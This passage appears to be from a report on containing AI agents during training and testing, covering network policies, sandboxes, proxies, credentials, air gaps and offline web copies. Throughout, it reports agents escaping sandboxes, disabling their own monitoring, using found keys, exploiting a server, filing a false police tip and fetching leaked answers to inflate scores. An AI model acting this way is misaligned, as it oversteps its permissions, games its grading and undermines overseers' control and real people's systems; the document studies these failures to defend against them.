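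Even an exception that looks harmless needs an end date. After July, OpenAI kept a few connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Its red-teaming agents, which attack the company's defences to find weaknesses, found vulnerabilities in almost all of these connections, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

### What a network rule cannot express

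A government statistics portal might have one form for requesting a table and another for sending a complaint, both of which send POST requests to the same domain, possibly to the same path. If the two requests differ only in what the agent typed, a network rule that checks only host, path and method can't allow the table request without also allowing the complaint.

Restricting the agent's clicks doesn't work either, because what a click does depends on the page. Meng and colleagues also found that an agent forbidden to open a site directly could reach it by searching for it and clicking the result. Their solution is to map each website's requests to named actions, such as ViewCart or PlaceOrder. A policy then allows each action, refuses it, or allows it on a condition, such as a total of no more than $50.

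Meng and colleagues made a map by hand for 51 GitLab functions, and they hope that site owners will publish their own. Until owners do, a developer that trains agents on hundreds of live sites must either write the maps itself or refuse whatever the maps do not cover. *ceLLMate* was also built for a different danger, in which malicious text on a web page takes control of a user's agent. It assumes that the agent can act only within web pages, but an agent with a command line can send requests without using the browser.

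Uchibeke proposes a more general check, called pre-action authorisation. Software intercepts each tool call before it runs and computes

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the tool call with its details, P is a signed record of what this agent may do, and Π is the set of rules for that kind of action. D is the decision (allow, deny or escalate to a person) and L is a signed log entry. The software first confirms that the agent's record is still valid and covers the action. It then looks up the rules and refuses the call if there are none or if the call breaks one. No AI model takes part, so the same inputs always produce the same decision.

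In Uchibeke's public test, people tried to talk an agent into forbidden actions for a prize of $5,000. They succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. The comparison gives little indication of how many legitimate actions the restrictive policy would also have stopped, and Uchibeke's company develops the system. The specification included escalation to a person, but the working version did not. Escalation would be of limited use in training anyway, because nobody can answer questions from thousands of simultaneous runs, so in practice the system would have to refuse those actions.

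Action checks work best when a tool does one recognisable thing, such as sending a payment. When an agent asks to run a program it has written, the check covers the command but not everything the program will do. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on network rules to restrict coding agents. Action checks matter more for agents confined to a browser.

### A policy for a coding task

The numbers in both policies below are placeholders. The checker reads the numbered rules from the top and applies the first one that fits.

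```
POLICY coding-task
In force: from the agent's first command until grading

1  REFUSE  this task's own project, its copies, its later versions
2  ALLOW   GET or HEAD to the Python package registry
3  REFUSE  everything else

Name lookups:  only for hosts that rule 2 allows
Volume:        500 requests per run; 20 per second for all runs
Credentials:   none
Exceptions:    security team approves; each ends after 14 days
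If the checker is missing or fails: stop the run
```

Suppose the agent needs a missing library and requests it from the registry. The request is a GET, the library is unrelated to the project under repair, and rule 2 allows the request.

Next, the agent asks the same registry for the newest release of the project it is repairing, which already contains the repair. The host and method are the same as before, but rule 1 comes first and blocks the request. Swapping the two rules would let the agent download the repair.

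Finally, the agent tries to publish a package of its own, as Claude Mythos 5 did in one of Anthropic's tests. Rule 3 blocks the upload because it is not a GET or HEAD request. The agent also has no publishing credentials. Host, path and method describe everything the agent may do, so the policy needs no separate check on actions.

### A policy for a web-research test

Rules for web research are harder to write because nobody knows beforehand which sites will have the answer. Meng and colleagues' system rejects any task that does not name its websites, which is safe but would rule out most research questions. The policy below is for a test that uses the live web. It allows a wide range of destinations and restricts what the agent does there.

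```
POLICY web-research-test
In force: from the agent's first command until its final answer
Tools:    a browser; no command line

Network rules
1  ALLOW   POST to the search provider and statistics.example
2  ALLOW   GET or HEAD to any public website
3  REFUSE  everything else

Action rules (every request must pass these as well)
4  ALLOW   Search at the search provider
5  ALLOW   QueryTable at statistics.example
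6  ALLOW   OpenPage, if a search result or open page links to it
7  REFUSE  any other action, or one the checker cannot name

Volume:       one page per second per site, for all runs
Credentials:  the search provider's key, kept outside the sandbox
Exceptions:   security team approves; each ends with the test
If the checker is missing or fails: stop the run
```

An agent's request for a table of hospital spending from the statistics portal passes rule 1, because the portal may receive POST requests, and rule 5, because the checker recognises the request as QueryTable.

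If the agent then sends a complaint about missing data through the portal's contact form, the network rules allow it for the same reason. But Rule 7 blocks it because SendComplaint is not a permitted action.

Later the agent follows a link to a small charity's website while forty other runs are reading the same site. The request passes both sets of rules, but the volume limit delays it.

### Four hard cases

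Suppose the agent in the web-research test also has a written instruction: "Read public pages only. Do not change anything, and do not get around a block." The cases below test whether the instruction and the policy define their terms well enough.

An old booking site has a "cancel" link that cancels a booking as soon as it is opened. The instruction forbids this, but the agent may not realise what the link does. The network rule allows the request because it is a GET. The action check also allows it, as OpenPage, unless someone has mapped the site and labelled the link as a cancellation. All three safeguards can fail together. The policy should define reading by its effect, as a request that leaves the owner's data unchanged apart from ordinary visit records. Without a map of the site, the best protection is to keep agents logged out, since pages open to everyone seldom offer much to cancel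 or delete.

That definition still allows queries that expose non-public information without changing anything. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* reports that a model researching wildfires sent crafted queries to a fire-history service in New South Wales and inferred details of its database that were not meant to be public. To exclude such queries, the policy would also have to limit the agent to the fields a form offers and the kinds of value each field expects.

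The next case is a file that no page links to but that anyone with its address can open. The agent guesses the address by changing the year in another address. The instruction doesn't clearly cover this case, because the file is public in one sense and the agent hasn't bypassed any block. The network rule allows the request, but the action check refuses it because rule 6 requires a link.

The definition of a link is open to dispute. In September, Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal after finding a way around repeated refusals. But *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that, in archived copies, the portal's own code pointed to an address that required no login. Neither side has released the agent's logs. Rule 6 would allow such a request if it covers addresses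 in a page's code, but not if it covers only visible links.

A workable compromise is to let the page contact the address automatically, as it does for any visitor, but to bar the agent from writing its own requests to that address. The policy could also say that once a site has refused a request, the agent may not try to get the same material another way. If the prime minister's account is accurate, this second rule would have forbidden the access no matter how open the address was.

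Access tokens cause a similar problem. Many websites give each visitor's browser a temporary token, without a login, to keep track of the visit. The instruction does not mention tokens, and the network rule allows page requests that carry them. But the credentials line permits only the search provider's key, so an action check that enforced it literally would refuse those requests, and many ordinary sites would stop working. The line should therefore also permit a token that a site issued to this browser during this run, provided the browser returns it only to that site.

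An agent should not use an access key it happens to find, even if the key works. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key associated with a health reporting system in Victoria, and retrieved configuration information and survey statistics. The rule is harder to apply when the key is in page code that every visitor downloads, because software cannot tell whether the owner put it there on purpose. The page can still send the key as it normally would, but the agent should not extract it for its own requests.

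In the last case, a test asks the agent to complete a practice copy of a benefits application. The copy fails to load, and the agent finds the real form on a ministry's website. The instruction to change nothing now conflicts with the task, but an agent that has been told everything is simulated may not see a conflict. The network rule lets the agent open the real form but blocks the submission, unless the form submits through a domain that the policy already allows. The action check has to permit an action called SubmitApplication for this test, so it blocks the real application only if the rule also limits that action to the practice site.

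After that refusal the agent cannot finish the task, so the run should end without a score. *Avalon-M1* points out that a training system can retry or drop an unscored run, but a mistaken zero trains the agent as if it had really failed. Giving a zero for every broken form would also favour runs in which the agent scored by finding another way in.

### Stricter limits for more capable models

OpenAI's ban on live internet access during training covers "all frontier models", according to its statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, so its less advanced models may follow different rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a similar link between capability and control in August, when OpenAI tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems.

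The case for tiers is that an open connection is more dangerous when the model using it can find new software flaws. Strict rules also cost money and break tasks, which is hard to justify for a small model that can do little damage. A threshold also forces a decision about access. For example, a rule tied to measured hacking ability could have made AISI reconsider open internet access before its tests in July.

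But weaker models also use whatever routes they find. The 120-billion-parameter model in *Avalon-M1* is much less capable than frontier models. In one set of coding tasks, the developers removed the answers from the project's history, but agents fetched the project or its published fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 runs. Those runs scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others, so training would have reinforced the behavior. Agents also probed the platform in 25 of the 147 training environments, although the developers found no case of an agent obtaining credentials.

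Capability is also hard to measure for this purpose. A model improves during training, so a test at the start can place it in a tier that soon becomes too low. A tier based on a single agent's results could also be too low, because agents working together can do more than one agent alone. With up to eight helpers, *Avalon-M1* raised its score on a test of mathematical proofs from 23.8% to 39.0%. Even a weak model can cause some of the harm, for example by filing a false complaint or using a leaked password.

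The rules on what an agent may do to other people's systems should be the same for every model because, for example, a false complaint wastes an official's time whichever model wrote it. Measured capability is more useful for deciding how strong the isolation must be, how many exceptions to grant and who may approve them. Developers would have to repeat the measurement during training and with agents working in groups, and tighten those controls as soon as a model crosses a capability threshold.

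## Enforcing the limits: isolation, network control and credentials

Software outside the agent has to enforce rules like the two policies above, and a persistent agent may look for ways around that software. Developers therefore isolate the agent's programs from the machine that runs them, control where its network traffic can go, and limit the passwords and keys it can use.

To open a file, start another program or send data over a network, a program has to make a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel controls the whole machine, so a program that exploits a flaw in it can take over the machine. Isolation technologies differ mainly in which kernel handles system calls from the agent's programs.

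### Containers

A container is a group of programs that the kernel keeps separate from the rest of the machine. They can access only their own files, processes and network connections. The kernel can also limit their memory use and block system calls they don't need.

Containers start quickly and use few resources, so they suit training. Liu and colleagues gave every attempt at a coding task its own container, and ran 252 of them at once on the spare capacity of the machine training the model.

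A well-configured container stops an agent from changing files outside its own area and from interfering with other runs. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a single kernel flaw can expose them all. In Liu and colleagues' setup, an agent that escaped its container would be on the machine that holds the model. Simple configuration mistakes can be as serious as kernel flaws. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that models could escape poorly configured containers. It also notes that large cloud providers typically use stronger isolation, while much open-source agent software still relies on ordinary containers.

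### A second kernel or a small virtual machine

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between a program and the machine's own kernel. This second kernel runs in user space, meaning that it has only the rights of an ordinary program. It intercepts the agent's system calls and handles most of them itself, so the real kernel receives a much narrower range of requests. An agent that exploits a flaw in gVisor still needs another flaw to take over the machine. The extra step slows down programs that make many system calls, and programs that depend on unusual kernel features may not work at all.

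gVisor doesn't decide which websites an agent may contact. *GitOps-Secured AI Workspaces*, a tutorial on running agents' code under gVisor, includes a test program that makes this clear. The program tries to obtain the machine's own cloud credentials, which should fail, and then to open a public website, which should succeed. An agent in that sandbox would have trouble damaging the machine but could still file a false complaint with a ministry.

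A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor separates it from the physical server, with help from the processor. Ordinary virtual machines also imitate many devices, such as displays, and the code for each device may contain a flaw. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who set OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to work on this kind of isolation and concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough.

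Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services, reduces the problem by emulating only a few devices. Kata Containers, an open-source project that runs containers inside small virtual machines, can use Firecracker while letting developers keep their usual container tools. According to a longer extract in the comments under Schneier's post, the agent could freeze a machine running Firecracker but did not escape, though the tester thought it might have escaped with more time. This single, time-limited test suggests that Firecracker is a much harder target, but it doesn't rule out an escape.

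OpenAI combines the two approaches. Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) describes the company's Linux design as a restricted container inside a lightweight virtual machine. If a task involves only one set of files, the container can expose just the folder they are in. An agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine and does not control the physical server. Firewalls and identity controls surround the server. Engadget reports that OpenAI still found ways out of several virtual machines in its own testing.

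### Firewalls and filtering proxies

A firewall outside the sandbox, on the host machine or elsewhere on the developer's network, can block traffic regardless of what the agent does inside. But basic firewalls filter by numerical address, which identifies websites unreliably. The firewall is therefore usually set to block everything except connections to a filtering proxy, a server that checks each request and passes on the permitted ones.

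Encryption normally hides the path and method of an agent's request from the proxy but leaves the host name visible. To enforce the coding policy in the previous section, which blocks one project on a package registry and permits the others, the proxy has to decrypt the request, inspect it, and open its own encrypted connection to the registry. Developers can arrange this by making the sandbox trust a certificate that they control, although programs that accept only the website's own certificate will fail.

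The proxy is also a complex program that reads data an agent chooses. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool. The flaw affected Envoy, which many companies use as a proxy, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Developers therefore have to isolate the proxy as well.

### Name lookup

Name lookups need their own control. One option is to give the sandbox a lookup service that answers only for approved names and never forwards other requests. After the September escape, OpenAI limited lookups to approved domains and approved record types (the kind of information requested, such as a site's numerical address), according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*.

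If all web traffic goes through a proxy, the sandbox may not need DNS lookups. The agent's program gives the proxy a host name, and the proxy finds the address after checking that the policy allows the host. Blocking lookups from the sandbox removes a route out of it, but some programs look up names themselves and will need changes.

### Internal package mirrors

A package mirror is a stored copy of a public registry on the developer's own network. Many services that look like mirrors are proxies that fetch a package from outside the first time someone requests it. They save storage, but an agent's request for a package they haven't stored can cause a connection to the internet.

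With a true mirror, a separate process downloads packages in advance, and the server that agents contact has no outside connection. An agent that took over this server would still be offline. The mirror also protects public registries from thousands of simultaneous requests. However, staff must predict which packages agents will need, and a malicious package that enters the mirror can reach every run. Agents should not be able to write to the mirror either, because they could use it to leave messages for each other.

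### Short-lived credentials

Some tasks need a credential, such as a token that opens a private code repository. A developer can issue a token that can only read that repository and that expires when the run ends. The agent could still misuse it during the run, but any copy would stop working afterward. With a permanent administrator key, the agent or anyone who obtained its files could change the repository months later.

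The developer can also keep the credential out of the sandbox. The agent sends its request without a key, and the proxy adds the key after checking the request. The agent can then use the service but cannot copy the key or give it to another agent.

Setting up a sandbox often exposes credentials. GitLab's *Security considerations* explains that a project's setup script runs outside the sandbox with the access tokens of whoever started the job. Anyone who can edit the project's configuration can therefore affect what runs with another person's tokens. An AI developer should run setup from a separate account with few rights and revoke its tokens before the agent starts.

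None of this stops an agent from using a stranger's password that it finds online, as OpenAI's agents did in May and July. To prevent that, the developer has to control where the agent can connect and what it can send.

### Every effect must pass through a check

Checking web requests does little if an agent can cause the same effect by another route. In September, OpenAI's filter blocked direct web connections, but DNS lookups still reached the internet.

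Connections within a machine can create similar gaps. Programs on the same computer use Unix sockets to communicate, and a program at the other end of a socket may have internet access that the sandbox lacks. A check on the sandbox's own network traffic would not detect requests made through that program. GitLab's sandbox has an option that opens all Unix sockets, but GitLab leaves it off by default and recommends it only when necessary and in trusted environments.

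To avoid such gaps, a developer can start with no connections and add each one along with its check. Shared folders, messages between agents, and any software that reads an agent's output should count as connections. Checking a few known connections is much easier than searching a finished system for a forgotten one.

### The agent must not be able to alter the control

Many programs read a setting that directs their web traffic through a proxy. If the setting is inside the sandbox, an agent may be able to change it, and a program may ignore it. Such settings help software find the proxy, but they don't count as containment. If a firewall outside the sandbox blocks every route except the proxy, a program that ignores the setting gets no connection.

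The files that configure a sandbox also need protection from the agents running in it. GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* lets agents write temporary files and moves the sandbox's settings to a folder that agents cannot write to. Without the move, the settings and the agents' temporary files could have ended up in the same writable place.

Pirch and colleagues found a related weakness in all four personal assistants they studied. The code that checked access to files ran with the same rights as the code that processed incoming text, so an attacker who took control of the text processing could also interfere with the check. The remedy is to run the check as a separate program under an account that the agent's programs cannot control.

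An agent may also weaken a control without trying to escape. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that in early October, two OpenAI agents doing internal programming tasks switched off parts of their own monitoring because they took ordinary coding instructions as permission. The misunderstanding would have been harmless if the agents hadn't been technically able to edit the monitoring.

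### An allowed service lends the agent its own reach

People usually judge an allowlist entry by what an agent could send to the destination. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) points out that they must also consider what the destination can contact. In July, OpenAI's agents gained internet access by taking control of the package service.

GitLab recommends limiting the package service's own connections to the registries it serves, so that an agent that takes over the service can use it to reach only those registries. The company also advises blocking functions that a sandbox never needs, such as the service's administration pages, since installing software only requires downloading files. Finally, it recommends protecting any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were open to the whole internet.

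This advice is sound, but an agent in control of the service might still be able to publish a package to the registries or send them thousands of requests. The registries are public infrastructure too, so a mirror with no outside connection is safer when the work allows it.

The principle covers every service on the list, including those that people may not think of as part of the task. For example, a logging server may accept data from every sandbox and also send email alerts. Before approving it, the developer should find out what else the server can connect to and remove any connections it doesn't need.

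### A sandbox that cannot start must stop the job

GitLab's agents use a sandbox tool made by Anthropic. If the tool is missing or cannot create the sandbox, GitLab runs the job anyway by default and prints a warning in the job's log. The network rules then have no effect, and the agent can contact any system that the underlying machine can reach. An administrator can require the sandbox, and the job then fails with an error if the sandbox is unavailable.

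GitLab also explains that this requirement is not a complete guarantee, because the job only checks for a command with the right name, and a project that supplies its own software image controls what that command does. For jobs that run without the sandbox, GitLab suggests a firewall on the host machine. This is the better safeguard in any case, because the project cannot replace it.

Continuing with a warning is a poor choice for training, where thousands of runs may start at once and nobody reads most of the logs. A single faulty software image could connect all of those runs to the internet. Continuing may be reasonable for a customer who wants a small job finished and will read the log.

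Stopping the job also disrupts work. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) reports that in June 2026, new projects with default settings could not start agent jobs when the sandbox was on, because its proxy did not support a type of connection that the agents had begun to use. During such an outage, staff will be tempted to turn the sandbox off. A developer needs a tested way to repair or roll back the sandbox quickly, and a rule that nobody can turn it off alone.

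### OpenAI's redesign in August 2026

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored code execution in a more limited form, then examined each kind of work to decide whether it could resume.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new requirement to use stronger sandboxes for code that a model writes and for software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. Such software might include the program that reads and grades an agent's answers. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are rights that an account holds even when it isn't using them.

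The most important change was to the network boundaries. In July, taking over the package service had let an agent get past them. OpenAI designed the new controls so that compromising a single sandbox or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.

The company says this required substantial engineering and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gives no figures. It applied the strictest level to all hacking-related work and to its Astra models, and much of the work on Astra was still on hold in mid-August. According to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", because it was also responding to Astra's hacking ability. Even so, removing shared services closely matches what went wrong in July.

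A month later, a misconfigured lookup service let an agent escape. The agent didn't need to compromise anything, so a rule that no single compromise should allow an escape would not have covered the case. The escape shows that one mistake by staff can have the same effect as one successful attack. It does not prove that the design was wrong, because OpenAI had only started to introduce its new requirements. Diario TI reports that OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers.

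OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that research needs different protection from the company's public products, because a model in development may not have finished its safety training. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, still relies on sandboxes for research, but emphasises alignment tests and close monitoring for models that OpenAI staff use internally.

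### How much a second barrier adds

A simple calculation shows why independence matters. All the inputs are invented. Suppose a developer carries out 2 million runs, and an agent gets past a barrier once in every 100,000 runs on average. With that barrier alone, the expected number of escapes is

2,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 20

Now add another barrier that is equally reliable. If the two fail for completely unrelated reasons, the expected number is

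2,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.0002

The developer could repeat the whole programme of 2 million runs about 5,000 times and expect one escape.

Real barriers often have something in common. Suppose that in 1% of the cases where the first barrier fails, the same cause also defeats the second. The expected number is then about

2,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 1/100 = 0.2

That risk is 100 times lower than with one barrier but 1,000 times higher than with two independent ones. The developer should now expect about one escape in every five programmes.

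A third barrier with the same weakness would leave the result at about 0.2. Reducing the overlap from 1% to 0.1% would lower it to 0.02, as would making the first barrier ten times as reliable with the same overlap. Reducing the overlap may be easier, for example by having a different team manage the firewall or using separate administrator accounts. OpenAI's package service was a shared weakness in July.

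The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that every run has the same, independent chance of failure. Agents that find a flaw may tell others about it, and they can keep exploiting it until somebody fixes it. The failure rate can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI reports that earlier models stopped at a sandbox's limits, while a newer one often kept trying. How often a barrier failed with older models is therefore a poor guide to how often it will fail with a new one.

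### Air gaps and logical isolation

An air gap removes the network connection that all software barriers leave in place. Under logical isolation, software controls that connection, so one wrong setting can put an agent online.

InfoCom reports that Steven Adler's main objection is the cost of moving research teams into the data centres. Staff would also have to carry every software update in and every result out.

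Adler also doubts whether the safety gain would justify the burden for a company that acted alone. If rival developers stayed online, their agents could still attack the same websites. But much of the benefit does not depend on what rivals do. Hugging Face would have avoided the July attack if OpenAI's tests had run behind an air gap. Adler's stronger argument is that logical isolation might provide most of the protection with much less burden.

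OpenAI chose logical isolation. Its researchers still run experiments remotely, and the company acknowledges that the system is not completely separate from outside networks. According to Diario TI, OpenAI says it needs certain connections to run and supervise experiments. Cutting off the logs, for example, would make it harder for staff to notice a misbehaving agent. But these connections are also possible routes out for an agent, as OpenAI's red-teaming agents found.

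A data diode, a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction, could reduce the risk. Logs could leave the training network through it, but no reply could come back. An agent might still put unwanted data into the logs, so they should go to a server with no internet connection. Data diodes don't suit logins or remote control, which need messages in both directions.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities with strict internal partitions and data diodes, and argues that developers could build them now with proven technology. These facilities would run finished models and protect them from foreign states. Training involves far more changes by far more people, so RAND's conclusion does not show whether an air-gapped training centre would be practical.

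Developers could instead use air gaps for a small part of their work. OpenAI already keeps its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. Tests of hacking ability would suit the same approach. They are especially risky because the models often run without their usual safeguards. They are also easier to isolate, since a test with a fixed set of tasks needs fewer daily changes than a training programme. A small team could work on site for a few weeks while the rest of the company kept working remotely.

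## Replacing the live internet, and deciding when a test may still use it

An agent on a closed network still needs pages to search, packages to install and, in a hacking test, something to attack. Without these, many tasks are impossible, and impossible tasks contributed to several of the incidents in 2026. A developer that closes the network therefore has to build replacements for the parts of the internet its tasks use.

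### Stored pages with their own search engine

A program called a crawler makes an offline copy of the web by visiting websites and saving their pages. Another program then builds an index, a record of which pages contain which words, so that a search doesn't have to go through every page. The agent gets one tool that searches the index and another that opens saved pages, or returns an error if a page is missing.

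Replacing that error with a visit to the real site would open the same route to the internet as a package service that fetches on demand, so the crawler has to finish before the run begins.

OpenAI's copy of the web consists of real content that the company saved and indexed in advance, according to Huxiu. Each task specifies which tools, files and services the agent may use alongside the copy, and agents can share resources only if the task allows them to work together.

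OpenAI also offers some business, education and healthcare customers a search option that uses stored pages, described in *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*. This option is separate from the training environment, but any stored copy of the web is likely to have limits similar to those Search Engine Roundtable lists. A web address works only if OpenAI has saved the page, some pages are older than others, and the results may not show when OpenAI saved them. Stored pages can also contain mistakes or malicious instructions. An agent that obeys a malicious instruction offline cannot send anything to the attacker, but if the run scores well, training may make the agent more likely to obey such instructions in future.

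Small gaps in a copy can make many tasks impossible. Suppose a question requires six particular pages, and the copy contains 95% of the pages that such questions need. If the gaps are random, the chance that all six pages are there is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

About a quarter of the questions would have no complete route to an answer. At 99% coverage, about 6% would have none. These numbers are invented, and an agent can often find the same fact on another page, so the real loss may be smaller. Still, a developer should solve each task inside the copy before giving it to an agent, and add any missing pages it needs.

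It should also remove pages that reveal the test's contents. OpenAI had not done this in September, when the search agent found BrowseComp's questions in the copy.

### Websites that respond to the agent

A saved page from an online shop can show a price, but it can't take an order. For tasks that involve forms or accounts, developers build simulated websites, each with a working program and a database. When an agent places an order, the program records it in the database. A grading program checks whether the order is correct, and the developer then resets the site for the next run.

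Huxiu compares OpenAI's environment with WebArena, a public set of working websites for testing agents, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that OpenAI uses simulated internet environments as well as stored pages.

On a simulated site, a false complaint wastes nobody's time. The developer can also see exactly what the agent changed, which is difficult on a site that belongs to someone else. But each simulated site takes work to build and maintain, and it has only the features its builders thought of.

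Simulated sites also break. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic found an unreleased research model had submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. The practice copy gave no protection because the model could still reach the real form, so developers should put simulated sites on a network with no route to the originals.

### Packages and target networks

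The package mirrors described in the previous section can also prevent cheating if the developer freezes their contents at a particular date. If a task is based on a bug reported in March, a mirror that holds only packages published before March cannot contain a later release that fixes the bug. The developer doesn't need a separate rule for each project whose newer versions contain the answer.

For a hacking test, testers replace the live internet with a copy of a target network. They set up virtual machines on a private network and install the software versions they want the agent to attack. They add invented staff accounts, documents and passwords, and hide a flag for the agent to retrieve. Anthropic began running such tests in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 challenges, and has since added harder ones in which models look for previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says most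 of these environments have no internet connection and that it tells the model this. Outside partners build some of the environments and help run them.

Irregular's tests for Anthropic and OpenAI went wrong partly because invented names matched real domains. Internet standards reserve a few endings, including ".test" and ".example", that nobody can register. A fictional company's domain with one of these endings won't match a real one on the public internet, even if somebody leaves the network open, but an agent may recognise the ending as a sign of a test. Testers who want a more natural name can register the domain themselves before they use it.

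### Anthropic's suspension on 9 October

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations after its models had misused ordinary public websites, several of which belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. It had already cut off access for some of its high-risk and hacking evaluations.

In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide, and the model sent the Philadelphia police a tip whose sender claimed to remember someone matching the description, although the page had not described a suspect. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't cover submitting forms. The police department marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to its crime centre.

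In another evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool, then found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there and finish its calculation. Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings file for a local government's property map and used them to reach data that normally costs money.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. But the model sent the tip on 18 July and Anthropic didn't find it until 28 September, and the Philadelphia police called that delay "unacceptable".

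As worded, the suspension covers internal evaluations, not training runs or tests by outside organisations. Anthropic announced no change to web access in its customer products. It dropped some public tests, moved others offline and restricted tools such as the one Claude uses to fetch web pages. It is also repairing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions.

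Anthropic has set no date for restoring access, and will do so when it has confirmed that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch this kind of behaviour. The company tested its new measures against the cases in its report, and they blocked every one. That is a reasonable minimum, but it is little evidence that the measures would block a case the company hasn't anticipated. Anthropic expects to disclose more cases as it reads more transcripts.

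### OpenAI's decision on 23 October

OpenAI announced two weeks later that it was training its frontier models without live internet access. It had resumed frontier training under this restriction on 1 October. Huxiu reports that the restriction covers all reinforcement learning on these models.

OpenAI's restrictions are wider than Anthropic's for training but looser for evaluations. The company says that "most evaluation" doesn't need the live internet, but it has not said which evaluations still do. Some supporting connections also remain, such as those for logging. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, the company says it aims to be able to prevent "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet" at all times. That wording would still allow access that OpenAI authorises.

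Engadget quotes OpenAI as saying the block will stay until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Diario TI notes that OpenAI didn't specify what those improvements would be, so an outsider can't tell when the condition has been met. OpenAI based the decision on the current state of alignment research, its monitoring systems and the security of internet infrastructure. It can improve its monitoring but has little control over how well a county government secures its website.

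OpenAI's policy on training had not changed by 18 November. The company repeated that it should conduct frontier training with no live internet access, and described network boundaries that cut off an entire computing cluster. It also explained that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release to customers. Models get broader access at each stage.

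### What a copy leaves out

A copy of the web starts to go out of date as soon as the crawler stops. This hardly matters when an agent is learning to search, because questions about last year's events require much the same skills as questions about today's. But a test of whether an agent can find tomorrow's train times needs current pages.

Logins are harder to replace. A simulated shop can give every agent a test account, but real sites also send codes to phones, end sessions without warning and flag sign-ins from new places. Developers can imitate these checks one at a time, but each site runs them differently and changes them without notice.

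Stored pages also contain only the responses the crawler received. A real site may return different results for each search, or load new map data as the visitor moves the map. A simulated site can reproduce some of this behavior, but an agent may learn the details of a few simulated sites instead of a general way to handle unfamiliar ones.

On a live forum, other people may answer a question, correct a mistake or object to what the agent is doing. Another AI model can play these people, although it may be more patient or easier to persuade than a real person. When testing for bad behaviour, simulating people has the advantage of not involving strangers. During the UK institute's July tests, for example, an agent pressed a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, and a simulated maintainer could have revealed the same tendency.

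Simulated sites could also teach agents that their actions have no real consequences. In one of Anthropic's hacking tests, Mythos 5 published a malicious package after convincing itself that it was in a simulation. If an agent trains only on simulated sites, that assumption holds until it starts working for a customer. It is unclear whether offline training makes agents more likely to assume they are in a simulation. Developers can at least penalise an agent on a simulated site for anything it would not be allowed to do on a real one, so that good behaviour doesn't depend on correctly guessing whether the site is real.

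### Do skills learned offline carry over?

OpenAI claims that models can "still learn to browse, search, and use applications" with a stored copy, according to ETV Bharat. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published measurements of how well those skills carry over to the live web.

To measure this directly, a developer would train two copies of the same model on matching tasks, one offline and the other on live sites, and test both on live sites whose owners had agreed. The nearest evidence is the comparison in *DeepResearcher*, but its fixed collections of text were much less like the web than OpenAI's copy is supposed to be, so the comparison doesn't show how much performance a model would lose by training on a good substitute.

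The evidence is better for coding. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on stored software projects, in sandboxes on a single machine. Its success rate rose from 47.4% to 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real bug reports. On two versions of a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, it rose from 25.0% to 38.3% and from 37.9% to 59.7%. What the model learned carried over to tasks outside its training set. But those tasks were also stored projects, so they resembled the training tasks more closely than the live web resembles an offline copy.

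Developers may therefore lose little by blocking network access for most coding tasks. The loss for browsing tasks is unknown, and OpenAI is in the best position to measure it.

### Leaks that raise scores

A closed network can also make test results more accurate. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, studied how much leaked answers raised scores on SWE-bench Pro. When it sealed two leaks, one model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

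The first model's lead over Cursor's therefore grew from 12.4 points to 19.0. The leaks had inflated both models' scores, Cursor's more than the other's. Cursor had little commercial reason to publish this result about its own product, which makes it more believable, but the figures are still the company's own.

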